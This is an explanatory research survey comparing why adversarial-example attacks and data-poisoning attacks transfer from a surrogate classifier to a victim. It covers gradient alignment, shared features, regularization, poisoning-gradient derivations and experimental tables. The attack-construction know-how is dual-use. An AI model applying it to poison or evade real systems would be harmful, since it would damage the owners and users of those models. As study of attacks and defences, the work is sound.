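# Do explanations of adversarial-example transfer also explain data-poisoning transfer?

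## How attacks transfer at test time, and what is different about training data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to defend the models. Much of the field concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or emails into a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it fits a collection of labeled examples. The parameters then stay fixed while the classifier labels new inputs. An attacker can interfere before the parameters are fixed or afterward.

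In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained model makes an error on it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In a common example, a few well-placed black and white stickers make a classifier misread a road sign that drivers still recognize. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists this as a physical attack.

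In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker changes some of the training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. An availability poison aims to lower the model's accuracy in general. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who trains a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and discards so much legitimate mail that it becomes unusable. A targeted poison changes the model's answer on one chosen input and ideally on nothing else. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) uses the example of an attacker who wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a fish as "hook". The attacker adds some subtly altered, correctly labeled pictures of hooks to the training set and leaves the photograph of the fish unchanged.

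Attackers seldom have access to the model they are after. A company that runs an image-recognition service has no reason to publish its parameters. So the attacker trains or downloads some other model, builds the attack against that one, and hopes for the best. The model the attacker has is the surrogate, the model the attacker wants to affect is the victim, and an attack transfers when it works on the victim too. (In a white-box attack the attacker knows the victim completely and needs no surrogate.)

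It isn't obvious why an image altered to defeat one network often defeats another with a different architecture, different training data and entirely different parameters. Researchers have developed three explanations for why these evasion attacks transfer: the two models' gradients align, the two models rely on the same fragile features, and the surrogate model used to craft the attack has a suitable capacity.

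### Gradients that point the same way

The loss is a number that grows as a model's answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters in a direction computed from the parameter gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. An evasion attacker can't change the parameters, so they raise the loss by changing the input. To do this they use the input gradient, the derivative of a trained model's loss with respect to its input, with the parameters fixed. For an image, the input gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would increase the loss most.

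Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage an attacker does by following the wrong model's input gradient. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $w$ for the victim's parameters and $\ell(y,x,w)$ for the victim's loss. The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$. If the perturbation is small, a straight-line approximation to the loss is good enough:

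$$\ell(y,x+\delta,w)\approx \ell(y,x,w)+\delta^\top g,\qquad g=\nabla_x\ell(y,x,w).$$

To do the most harm, $\delta$ should point along $g$. But $g$ belongs to the victim, and the attacker only has the surrogate's input gradient, $\hat g$. The best perturbation against the surrogate is a full-length step in that direction, $\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|$. Putting it into the victim's loss gives the increase

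$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two input gradients. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve.

Suppose an input has only two pixels, the victim's input gradient is $g=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the attacker may move the input by $\varepsilon=0.1$. A white-box attacker raises the loss by $0.1\times5=0.5$. An attacker whose surrogate has the input gradient $\hat g=(4,3)$ moves the input by $(0.08,\,0.06)$ instead. The cosine between the two gradients is $(4\cdot3+3\cdot4)/(5\cdot5)=0.96$, so the victim's loss rises by $0.1\times5\times0.96=0.48$. If the surrogate's gradient is $\hat g=(4,-3)$, the cosine is zero, and the attack raises the surrogate's loss by as much as before but, to a first approximation, does not change the victim's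 loss.

The length of the surrogate's gradient has dropped out of the formula. What remains is $\|g\|$, which measures how vulnerable the victim is whoever attacks it, and $\cos\theta$, the input-gradient alignment, which depends on the pair. (If the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in many image experiments, the best step uses only the signs of the gradient's components. The formula changes a little and the idea doesn't.)

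Demontis and colleagues tested how attacks transfer between models, using handwritten eights and nines, among other data. They trained victim models on 5,900 images and surrogate models on a different 5,900, using support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's input gradients aligned more closely with the victim's.

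The formula predicts which surrogate will work about as well as one could ask, at least when perturbations are small or the loss is nearly linear, but it leaves mostly unexplained why transfer happens at all. These digit images have 784 pixels, and two random directions in a space of 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Independently trained models are much better aligned than that, and the formula doesn't explain why.

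### Features that both models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a reason. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number: how furry an image is, say, or how strongly some faint texture runs through it. Take two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average,

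$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation the attacker is allowed,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It predicts the label on ordinary data, and a small perturbation can reverse it.

Ordinary training does not discourage a model from relying on such features, because it only minimizes the loss, and a faint texture that predicts "cat" is as good for that as a pair of ears. Two networks that learn from similar data will probably both pick up the texture. A perturbation that reverses it for the surrogate then reverses it for the victim as well. On this view, the alignment of input gradients is a symptom of both models relying on the same patterns in the image.

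If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, attacks should transfer best to the architectures most likely to learn the surrogate's features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, as the surrogate. To measure how readily other architectures learn its features, they trained five architectures on the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, labeled with the wrong classes it had assigned to them, and scored each on ordinary test images. They then counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples worked on normally trained networks of the same architectures. The attacks transferred more often to the architectures with higher scores. The prediction could easily have failed, so this result supports the account, but it is a correlation based on only five architectures and one surrogate.

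### Smoother surrogates

Capacity is how complex a function a model can fit. It depends on the model's size and on regularization, a penalty during training that keeps the parameters small and the function smooth. Demontis and colleagues found that, within each type of classifier, heavily regularized victims had smaller input gradients and were harder to attack. They also found that heavily regularized surrogates were better for the attacker.

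Their explanation for the surrogate's side goes like this. The attacker climbs the surrogate's loss, step by step, looking for a peak. A high-capacity surrogate has a jagged loss with many small peaks, and the climb tends to end on one of them. Train the same kind of model on a fresh sample of data and that peak has moved, so the attack may fail even against a near-twin of the surrogate. A smoother model has fewer and broader peaks, which are more likely to exist in the victim too. To put a number on this, they used the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point over different training sets $D$,

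$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w)\big]^2,$$

where $\hat w$ stands for the parameters that the surrogate learns from $D$. Low variance goes with good transfer. The comparison only makes sense between models of one type. Nobody can conclude from $V$ that a support vector machine is a better surrogate than a neural network.

### How the explanations have held up for evasion

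Smoothness only partly explains how good a surrogate is. Adversarial training, a defense in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, makes a network smoother, and larger perturbations in training make it smoother still. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that surrogates first improve and then get worse as these perturbations grow. If smoothness were all that mattered, they would keep improving.

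They traced this to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which is roughly how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. They measured gradient similarity by the same cosine as above. Stronger adversarial training kept improving smoothness but reducing similarity, and past some point the lower similarity hurt transfer more than the added smoothness helped. They hypothesize that adversarial examples shift the distribution of the training data, so the surrogate no longer learns from the same kind of data as the victim. Common data augmentations, such as blending two images or cutting patches out of them, also reduced similarity and produced worse surrogates, even when they improved the surrogate's own accuracy. The best surrogates came from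 methods that smooth the model without altering its data.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted a lower bound on the probability of transfer. It contains a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{2-2S}$, where $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' input gradients on any example in the data. The penalty is zero when the gradients point the same way on every example, and it grows as they diverge. The curvature of the two losses appears elsewhere in the bound. Because $S$ is a worst case, a single image on which the gradients disagree makes the guarantee weak, so the bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting a success rate. It also shows that capacity and alignment aren't independent, since whatever smooths the surrogate may also change the direction of its gradients.

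Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this account. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used standard and adversarially trained surrogates to attack eight victim models of each kind. The table gives the victims' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means better transfer.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Standard victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
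| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

In each column, where the victims are the same, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than attacks from standard ones. The gap is far larger when the victims are also adversarially trained, as we would expect if adversarially trained models share features that standard models lack.

But a more robust surrogate isn't necessarily better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended models by how well they withstand a strong white-box attack, picks surrogates from across the ranking and tries nine transfer attacks on the other defended models. The surrogate's robustness made no significant difference. Because all the models were defended, the result doesn't rule out a gap between defended and undefended surrogates, but it does count against using white-box robustness to choose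 among defended ones.

Two newer papers also give some support to the idea that simple surrogates are good ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted how strongly two image networks favor simple functions, and the surrogates with the strongest preference gave the most effective attacks. One intermediate setting was an exception, possibly because that surrogate had become more robust. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 98.4% with VGG16 as the surrogate, and tentatively attributes this to that network's simpler and more generic features. VGG16 has far more parameters than a ResNet-50, so "simple" can't mean small here, and a capacity explanation that relies on simplicity needs a better measure than size.

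A more basic doubt is whether high success rates show that models share a weakness. Many experiments let the attacker change every pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255 and count any wrong answer as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that changes this large can degrade an image for any model, whether or not the models have a weakness in common. They tested seven attacks, using a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The best attack's average success rate on the victim models was 71.9% under the usual rules, 14.3% when the limit was 4 steps, and 11.7% when the limit stayed at 16 but the attack had to produce one particular wrong label. Most of the attacks still fooled the surrogate under the 4-step limit, so the lower success rate there reflected a loss of transfer.

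The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. Under the usual rules, a plain gradient attack from the standard ResNet-50 succeeded 6.2% of the time. The same attack from an adversarially trained network of another design succeeded 78.5% of the time, more than any of the specialized methods did from the ResNet-50. Sharing an architecture didn't help much. With the limit at 4 steps, the plain attack from a standard ResNet-50 worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, while adversarially trained surrogates of three other architectures reached about 7% on the same victim. Awad and colleagues used the 16-step limit, and the ordering they found also holds under this stricter one, at least in this comparison, but the effect is smaller. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers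 on transfer attacks and found no standard way of evaluating them. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and high ones are weak evidence that models share anything in particular.

Non-robust features also don't explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one trained network. These examples don't transfer between models, and a new model can't learn the task from them. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this. They claimed that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and the source of those that transfer.

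Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often adversarial examples exploit quirks of the attacked network. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and checked how far each adversarial example moved the copies' averaged output, on a scale where 1 is a shift as large as the one between real images of the two classes. With a limit of 3 steps per pixel, 39.6% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1, so they were classed as exploiting quirks. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Larger perturbations thus mostly exploit features of the data, which may be why attacks that perturb up to the limit tend to transfer better than attacks that stop at the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

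The score is a measure of transfer, so it can't show on its own that shared features cause transfer. In a separate check, ordinary augmentations such as cropping and rotation left about 95% of normal adversarial examples with their wrong label, but returned about 86% of the deliberately non-transferring ones to the correct label. We would expect this if only the normal examples contain something that a network treats as a real feature of the image.

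*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports another kind of limit on transfer. Attacks on the input image transferred between classifiers, as usual, but attacks that perturbed a network's internal representation (the numbers inside one of its layers) mostly did not. The most successful internal attacks were on the first layer, closest to the image. This makes sense if networks learn the same features from images but encode them in different feature spaces. An attack that depends on how the surrogate's layers encode those features may then fail on a victim that encodes them differently.

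### Attacks that go through training

In all of this the victim has stood still. Its parameters are fixed, the attacker changes the input, and the loss responds directly. A poison has no such direct route, and Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's problem with one optimization inside another:

$$\max_{x'}\;L(D_{\text{val}},w^\star)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w^\star\in\arg\min_w\;\mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}}\cup\{(x',y)\},\,w\big).$$

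The inner line is the victim's training, which finds the parameters $w^\star$ that minimize the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean training data $D_{\text{tr}}$ together with the poison $x'$ and its label $y$. The outer line is the attacker's objective. For an availability poison, this is the trained model's loss $L$ on clean data $D_{\text{val}}$, which the attacker wants to be high. For a targeted poison, the objective would instead measure how confidently the model gives the attacker's label to the chosen input. An attacker who doesn't know the victim solves the problem with the surrogate's training on the inner line, and the resulting poison is then used in a different training run, the victim's.

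The poison $x'$ doesn't appear in the outer line and affects the model's answers on the clean inputs there only through $w^\star$. The relevant derivative is therefore the poisoning gradient, rather than the input gradient that the argument for evasion relied on. The poisoning gradient is the derivative of the victim's loss on clean data with respect to a training point, taking into account how that point affects training.

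The formula is also tidier than reality, since it treats training as a machine that returns the best parameters for a given data set. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before it has reached the bottom of any of them. It proceeds by small steps,

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}}\cup\{(x',y)\},\,w_t\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The sequence from the initial parameters $w_0$ to the final ones is the training trajectory. At each step the poison contributes a little to the parameter gradient, and each step determines where the next gradient is taken. Early differences can therefore grow.

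A poison's effect depends on the rest of the training data and on how the model is trained, even in a very simple model. Suppose the model is a single number $w$ that training fits to the average of the data by gradient descent on half the mean squared error. Nine clean points average 0, and the attacker adds a tenth with the value 10. The best fit moves from 0 to 1. With 99 clean points, the same poison moves it only to 0.1. With nine clean points, a starting value of $w_0=0$ and a step size of $\eta=0.1$, the model reaches 0.41 after five steps and is almost at 1 after fifty. If it starts at $w_0=2$, it is at 1.59 after five steps. In this model the starting point stops mattering if training goes on long enough, because the loss has only one minimum. A neural network's loss can have several, and both the initialization and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can affect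 which one training reaches.

These things stay fixed during an evasion attack, but in a poisoning attack they may all differ between surrogate and victim, even when both use the same architecture and almost the same data. The attacker may therefore need the two models to share data influence, which is how much a model's outputs change when someone adds, removes or alters given training examples and retrains the model. Two models could agree on every ordinary input and every adversarial example and still respond differently to the same change in their training data.

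Experiments must settle whether these explanations also apply to data poisoning, and each predicts something different. If gradient alignment explains transfer, a poison should work best on victims whose gradients point the same way as the surrogate's, as long as the gradients compared are the ones the attack uses. If shared features explain it, a poison should work on any victim that learns the same patterns, regardless of initialization or training time. If capacity explains it, poisons made with smooth surrogates should transfer better. The outcome could also depend on a detail of training that none of the three explanations includes.

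## Linear and kernel classifiers: the same formula with a different gradient

The formula for evasion multiplies the size of the attacker's change by the length of the victim's gradient and by the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. The argument only requires the loss to be roughly linear in whatever the attacker changes, which need not be a test input. Demontis and colleagues therefore applied it to availability poisons, where the attacker changes a training point and the relevant gradient is the poisoning gradient.

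They worked mostly with simple classifiers, for which this gradient has an exact formula. A linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. Ridge classifiers, logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs) are all linear classifiers, but they minimize different losses in training. A kernel SVM scores an input by its similarity to some of the training examples, so the boundary between the classes can be curved.

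### Deriving the poisoning gradient

As before, $x'$ is the poison, $w^\star$ the trained parameters, $\mathcal L$ the training loss and $L$ the loss on clean validation data. In a linear classifier the poison affects $L$ only through $w^\star$, so the chain rule gives the poisoning gradient as

$$p=\Big(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x'}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w L(D_{\text{val}},w^\star).$$

The awkward part is $\partial w^\star/\partial x'$, the change in the trained parameters when the poison moves. The attacker could estimate it by retraining after every tiny move, but there is a shortcut if training has converged. At a minimum of the training loss, the parameter gradient is zero:

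$$\nabla_w\mathcal L\big(D_{\text{tr}}\cup\{(x',y)\},\,w^\star\big)=0.$$

This has to stay true as the poison moves. If $x'$ shifts a little, the gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero, and the parameters must shift until it is. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x'$ turns that into an equation,

$$\nabla_{x'}\nabla_w\mathcal L+\Big(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x'}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w^2\mathcal L=0,$$

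and solving it for the unknown derivative and substituting the answer gives

$$p=-\,\big(\nabla_{x'}\nabla_w\mathcal L\big)\,\big(\nabla_w^2\mathcal L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_wL(D_{\text{val}},w^\star).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The parameter gradient on the validation data, $\nabla_wL$, is the direction the attacker wants the parameters to move, because clean-data loss rises fastest that way. The Hessian, $\nabla_w^2\mathcal L$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts a push on the parameters into a movement. A push barely moves the parameters where the training loss curves steeply, because the other training points hold them in place, but the same push moves them a long way where the loss is flat. The mixed derivative, $\nabla_{x'}\nabla_w\mathcal L$, is the rate at which the poison's push on each parameter changes as the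 attacker changes each of the poison's features. Clean training points don't contribute to it, because they don't depend on $x'$.

The formula agrees with the earlier example of a model that fits the average of its data. With $n$ points in total, the mixed derivative is $-1/n$ and the curvature is 1, so moving the poison by one unit moves the fit by $1/n$.

For a kernel SVM, the gradient has one more term, $\nabla_{x'}L$, because the poison can become one of the stored examples and then directly affect the score of a validation point. The whole gradient is proportional to the weight the SVM gives the poison. Weak regularization allows larger weights, which is one reason to expect weakly regularized SVMs to be easier to poison.

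Suppose now that the attacker computes the surrogate's poisoning gradient $\hat p$ and moves the poison a distance $\varepsilon$ along it. The victim's validation loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\varepsilon\,\|p\|\cos\theta_p,$$

where $\theta_p$ is the angle between $\hat p$ and $p$. This is the evasion formula with $p$ in place of the input gradient. Demontis and colleagues carry over all three of their evasion metrics in this way: the size of the victim's gradient, the alignment of the two gradients, and the variance of the surrogate's loss over different training sets, with the validation loss replacing the loss on a single input.

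The theory holds for poisoning only because the poisoning gradient replaces the input gradient. The input gradient depends only on the trained model, while the poisoning gradient also depends on the curvature of the training loss. Two models can therefore have identical input gradients but very different poisoning gradients.

### Two models that agree on every input

Suppose two least-squares models each have two features and no intercept. Model A trains on ten copies of the point $(1,0)$ and one copy of $(0,1)$. Model B trains on one copy of $(1,0)$ and ten of $(0,1)$. Every label is 1. Both models fit their data perfectly with the weights $w=(1,1)$, so they make the same prediction for every input.

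With a loss of half the squared error, the input gradient at a point $x$ with label $y$ is $(w^\top x-y)\,w$. Both models have the same gradient at every point, so the cosine similarity between their gradients is 1 wherever the gradient isn't zero. Any evasion attack on A works equally well on B.

The Hessian of the training loss is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the training points, which is $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ for A and $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ for B. Let the validation data be the single point $(1,1)$ with label 1. Both models predict 2, an error of 1, so the parameter gradient of the validation loss is $(1,1)$ for both.

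The attacker adds a poison at the origin with label 1 and a small weight $\alpha$ in the training loss. There it is harmless. Every choice of weights predicts 0 at the origin, so training can't improve the fit to the poison and the weights stay at $(1,1)$. But the mixed derivative there is $-\alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so moving the poison would have an effect:

$$p_A=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad p_B=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \cos\theta_p=\frac{0.1+0.1}{1.01}\approx0.20.$$

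An attacker who uses A as the surrogate to harm B does about a fifth of the damage that an attacker with access to B would do. A's gradient points along the second feature, where A is easy to move because it has only one training example, while B has ten. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the poison moves to $(0,\,0.5)$, A's second weight rises from 1 to 1.024 and B's only to 1.0025.

Regularization also changes the curvature. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. With $\lambda=10$, A's curvatures of 10 and 1 become 20 and 11, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 1.8. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which changes the other two factors. Two models trained on the same data can therefore respond differently to the same poison if one is more heavily regularized.

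### The experiments on digits and faces

For their main poisoning experiment, Demontis and colleagues again trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, but with only 500 training images. They used 1,000 validation images to build the poisons and another 1,000 images to measure test error, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The largest attack added 125 poisons, or 20% of the enlarged training set.

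The surrogates were linear SVMs, kernel SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each in a strongly and a weakly regularized version. The victims were the same eight models plus two random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), two small fully connected neural networks and one convolutional network.

In white-box poisoning attacks, as in evasion, weakly regularized victims were more vulnerable than strongly regularized ones of the same type. Strongly regularized surrogates had worked better in evasion, but poisoning usually worked better when the surrogate's regularization matched the victim's. The table gives the victim's test error with 20% poison when surrogate and victim are of the same type. Without poison, these victims misclassify 3% to 5% of the test images.

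| Victim | Strongly regularized surrogate | Weakly regularized surrogate | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, strongly regularized | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Linear SVM, weakly regularized | 10% | 29% | 34% |
| Kernel SVM, strongly regularized | 13% | 4% | 14% |
| Kernel SVM, weakly regularized | 10% | 42% | 37% |
| Logistic regression, strongly regularized | 26% | 8% | 28% |
| Logistic regression, weakly regularized | 37% | 32% | 31% |
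| Ridge, strongly regularized | 30% | 25% | 32% |
| Ridge, weakly regularized | 34% | 30% | 32% |

The matching surrogate did better in six of the eight rows. In the other two, where the victims were weakly regularized logistic and ridge classifiers, the strongly regularized surrogates did slightly better. For the two kinds of SVM, the effect of matching is large, and a mismatched surrogate can make the attack almost ineffective. For example, poisons from a weakly regularized kernel SVM left the strongly regularized one at 4% error.

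Among SVM surrogates on the digits, higher loss variance went with better poisoning transfer, contrary to the capacity explanation in its evasion form, which favors surrogates with low variance. Averaged over all 13 victims, poisons from the weakly regularized linear SVM led to 11% error, against 6% for the strongly regularized one. For logistic and ridge surrogates, strong regularization still helped. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the poisoning objective is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so smoothing it further helps little and alignment matters more.

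They tested how well alignment predicts transfer by correlating the cosine for each surrogate and victim with the error that the transferred attack caused, divided by the error from a white-box attack. The correlation was 0.91 for evasion on the digits, but only 0.31 for poisoning, both on the digits and on a second data set of faces. With 64 pairs of models, 0.31 is statistically significant, but in a straight-line fit it accounts for about a tenth of the variation, compared with more than four fifths for 0.91. Alignment was better at predicting whether the surrogate's poison would resemble the poison an attacker with full knowledge of the victim would have built (a correlation of 0.65 on the digits and 0.45 on the faces, compared with 0.99 for evasion on the digits). So alignment computed with the right gradient gives some information about poisoning transfer, but far less than the shared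 formula would suggest.

Part of the trouble may be that the formula is only a linear approximation. To first order, no attacker can beat a white-box attacker who moves the poison the same distance, but some transferred poisons did. The strongly regularized linear SVM reached 9% error under a white-box attack and 26% under poisons from strongly regularized logistic regression. The white-box attacker can also get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss, and Demontis and colleagues think a smoother surrogate sometimes leads to a higher one. This old argument for smooth surrogates may well be right in these cases, but it isn't a reliable rule for choosing a surrogate here.

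The approximation also requires the changes to be small, but the poisons built against strongly regularized models were visibly distorted digits. Poisons for weakly regularized models needed only slight changes.

None of the poisoned digits raised the random forests' error above 6%, compared with 5% without poison. The neural networks' error also stayed low, between 3% and 6%, when the poisons came from strongly regularized linear surrogates, but poisons from a weakly regularized linear SVM raised it to between 10% and 12%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests and networks have enough capacity to fit a few strange points without changing their predictions elsewhere. If so, high capacity can protect a victim from poisoning, even though, within one type of classifier, the higher-capacity version is more vulnerable.

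The faces came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of famous people. The classifiers had to tell one person from five others, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. Strongly and weakly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly for any of the four types, which the researchers attributed to the small training sets. The networks also no longer resisted poisons from simple surrogates. Poisons from strongly regularized logistic regression raised the error of the two fully connected networks from 16–17% to 33%, so the networks' resistance on the digits was not simply due to their being networks.

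These poisoning experiments did not use a neural network as a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues considered efficient availability attacks on networks an open problem, because each step of the attack includes a training run and a network's loss has many minima. The derivation also fits networks poorly. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), which uses the same derivation, states that the training loss must be at a stationary point, to good numerical accuracy, and that its Hessian must be invertible. The paper avoids these requirements by differentiating through a limited number of training steps, which makes the result depend on how training proceeds.

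### Neural networks as surrogates

That 2017 paper did use a neural network as a surrogate, but a tiny one with ten hidden neurons. The data were emails (spam or not) and programs (ransomware or not), with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisons. Poisons transferred easily between two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline. They did less but still noticeable harm to the network. Poisons built against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

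*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found nearly the reverse on the full ten-class digit data, with poisons equal to 3% of the training set. The table shows the drop in the victim's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Logistic regression victim | Fully connected network victim | Convolutional network victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
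| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The convolutional network was the best surrogate overall, and its poisons harmed even logistic regression more than poisons built against logistic regression itself. Logistic regression was not the best surrogate for any of the three victims, so a rule of choosing simple surrogates would have failed here. A rule of matching the surrogate to the victim would have picked the best surrogate for both networks. But both rules come from comparing more and less regularized versions of one type of classifier, and this experiment compares different types, so it is only indirect evidence about regularization. The experiment also did not measure gradient alignment, so it is unclear whether the convolutional network's poisoning gradients pointed in more useful directions.

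Its attack also tests the derivation. It uses the same product of mixed derivative, inverse Hessian and parameter gradient, but recomputes it as the surrogate trains. When the researchers kept the surrogate's parameters fixed during the attack, the drop shrank from 2.79 points to 0.05 for logistic regression and from 1.50 to 0.02 for the fully connected network, so a poison built without tracking the surrogate's response to it has almost no effect here.

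In the same paper, two older attacks on SVMs and similar models became less effective as the training set grew, with the share of poison held at 3%. The large errors in the earlier experiments may therefore be partly due to the small training sets, which is a reason to be careful with results from 500 images.

### Does the victim's regularization have to match?

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, repeats the advice to match the victim. Some later results suggest that the match need not be close, at least for other goals. *MetaPoison* (2020) built targeted poisons on an unregularized convolutional network, and they still worked on victims trained with regularization and with other learning rates and batch sizes. This doesn't refute the SVM results, because changing one prediction is easier than lowering overall accuracy, but it suggests that the regularization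 penalty is not crucial for every poison.

A more basic objection is that poisoning can change the victim's regularization. People usually choose its strength by testing on held-out data, and a poisoned training set can change which strength works best. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) tuned the victim's regularization on a small trusted data set while optimizing the poison against it. The chosen strength rose with the number of poisons, which weakened the attack. They conclude that experiments with a fixed penalty make classifiers look more fragile than they are. Their attacks were white-box, so they did not measure transfer, but it seems to follow that a surrogate that matches the victim's penalty on clean data may no longer match it after poisoning. An attacker without access to the victim would have to imitate the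 way its penalty is chosen.

The evidence is stronger for the claim about victims than for the claim about surrogates. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that strongly regularized deep networks were hard to poison when they trained without added noise, although the regularization lowered clean accuracy on the attacked class from 99% to 92%. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) develops a theory of how regularization and the share of poisoned data affect an attack on linear regression, and reports that the theory extends to convolutional and transformer networks. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), the poison was a small L-shaped mark on some of the training images, which the model learned to associate with the attacker's label. More regularization made the attack less successful but always lowered accuracy. These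 results concern $\|p\|$, the victim's own sensitivity, rather than the angle, and none of them requires a surrogate.

### What the three metrics leave out

The metrics describe gradients and losses but not the distribution of the data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why the best attacks ruin linear classifiers on some data sets and barely affect them on others. They proved that a linear classifier can resist even an optimal attack on Gaussian classes if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can place poisons only within a small region. They found that these properties largely explain the differences between standard data sets. Similar properties could also explain the contrast between digits and faces, though nobody has shown this for the transfer results.

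The poisoning gradient may also be less essential than the derivation suggests. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) reports settings in which a simple heuristic poisons SVMs and logistic regression effectively, without solving the optimization problem that contains the training run. The 2017 attack also started each poison as a copy of a training example with the label flipped. That copy can do harm before the attacker moves it, and the formula covers only the additional harm from moving it. Some transfer may therefore come from the mislabeling itself, which hurts many linear classifiers whether or not their poisoning gradients align, and this would help explain the weak correlation.

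The training loss $\mathcal L$ appears in two of the three factors, so a victim that learns by another method should have a different poisoning gradient even with the same data and architecture. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) found that attacks became much less effective when the victim used a different learning algorithm from the one the attacker had assumed. This matches the formula's prediction, although the paper did not test the formula.

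Even in evasion, alignment doesn't always predict transfer. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between input-gradient alignment and damage, far from significant. The researchers attribute this to a fault in how they fitted a surrogate, and they compared few pairs of models, so the result is weak evidence against the theory. But the attacks also affected the kernel classifiers, even though their measured alignment with the surrogates was no better than random.

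The supposed robustness of neural networks to poisoning depends on what the attacker can do. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2025) reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing with poisoned data alone, but its attacker could intervene at every step of the victim's training. An attacker who relies on transfer has to choose the poisons before training begins.

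## Evasion and poisoning compared under the same limits on the attacker's knowledge

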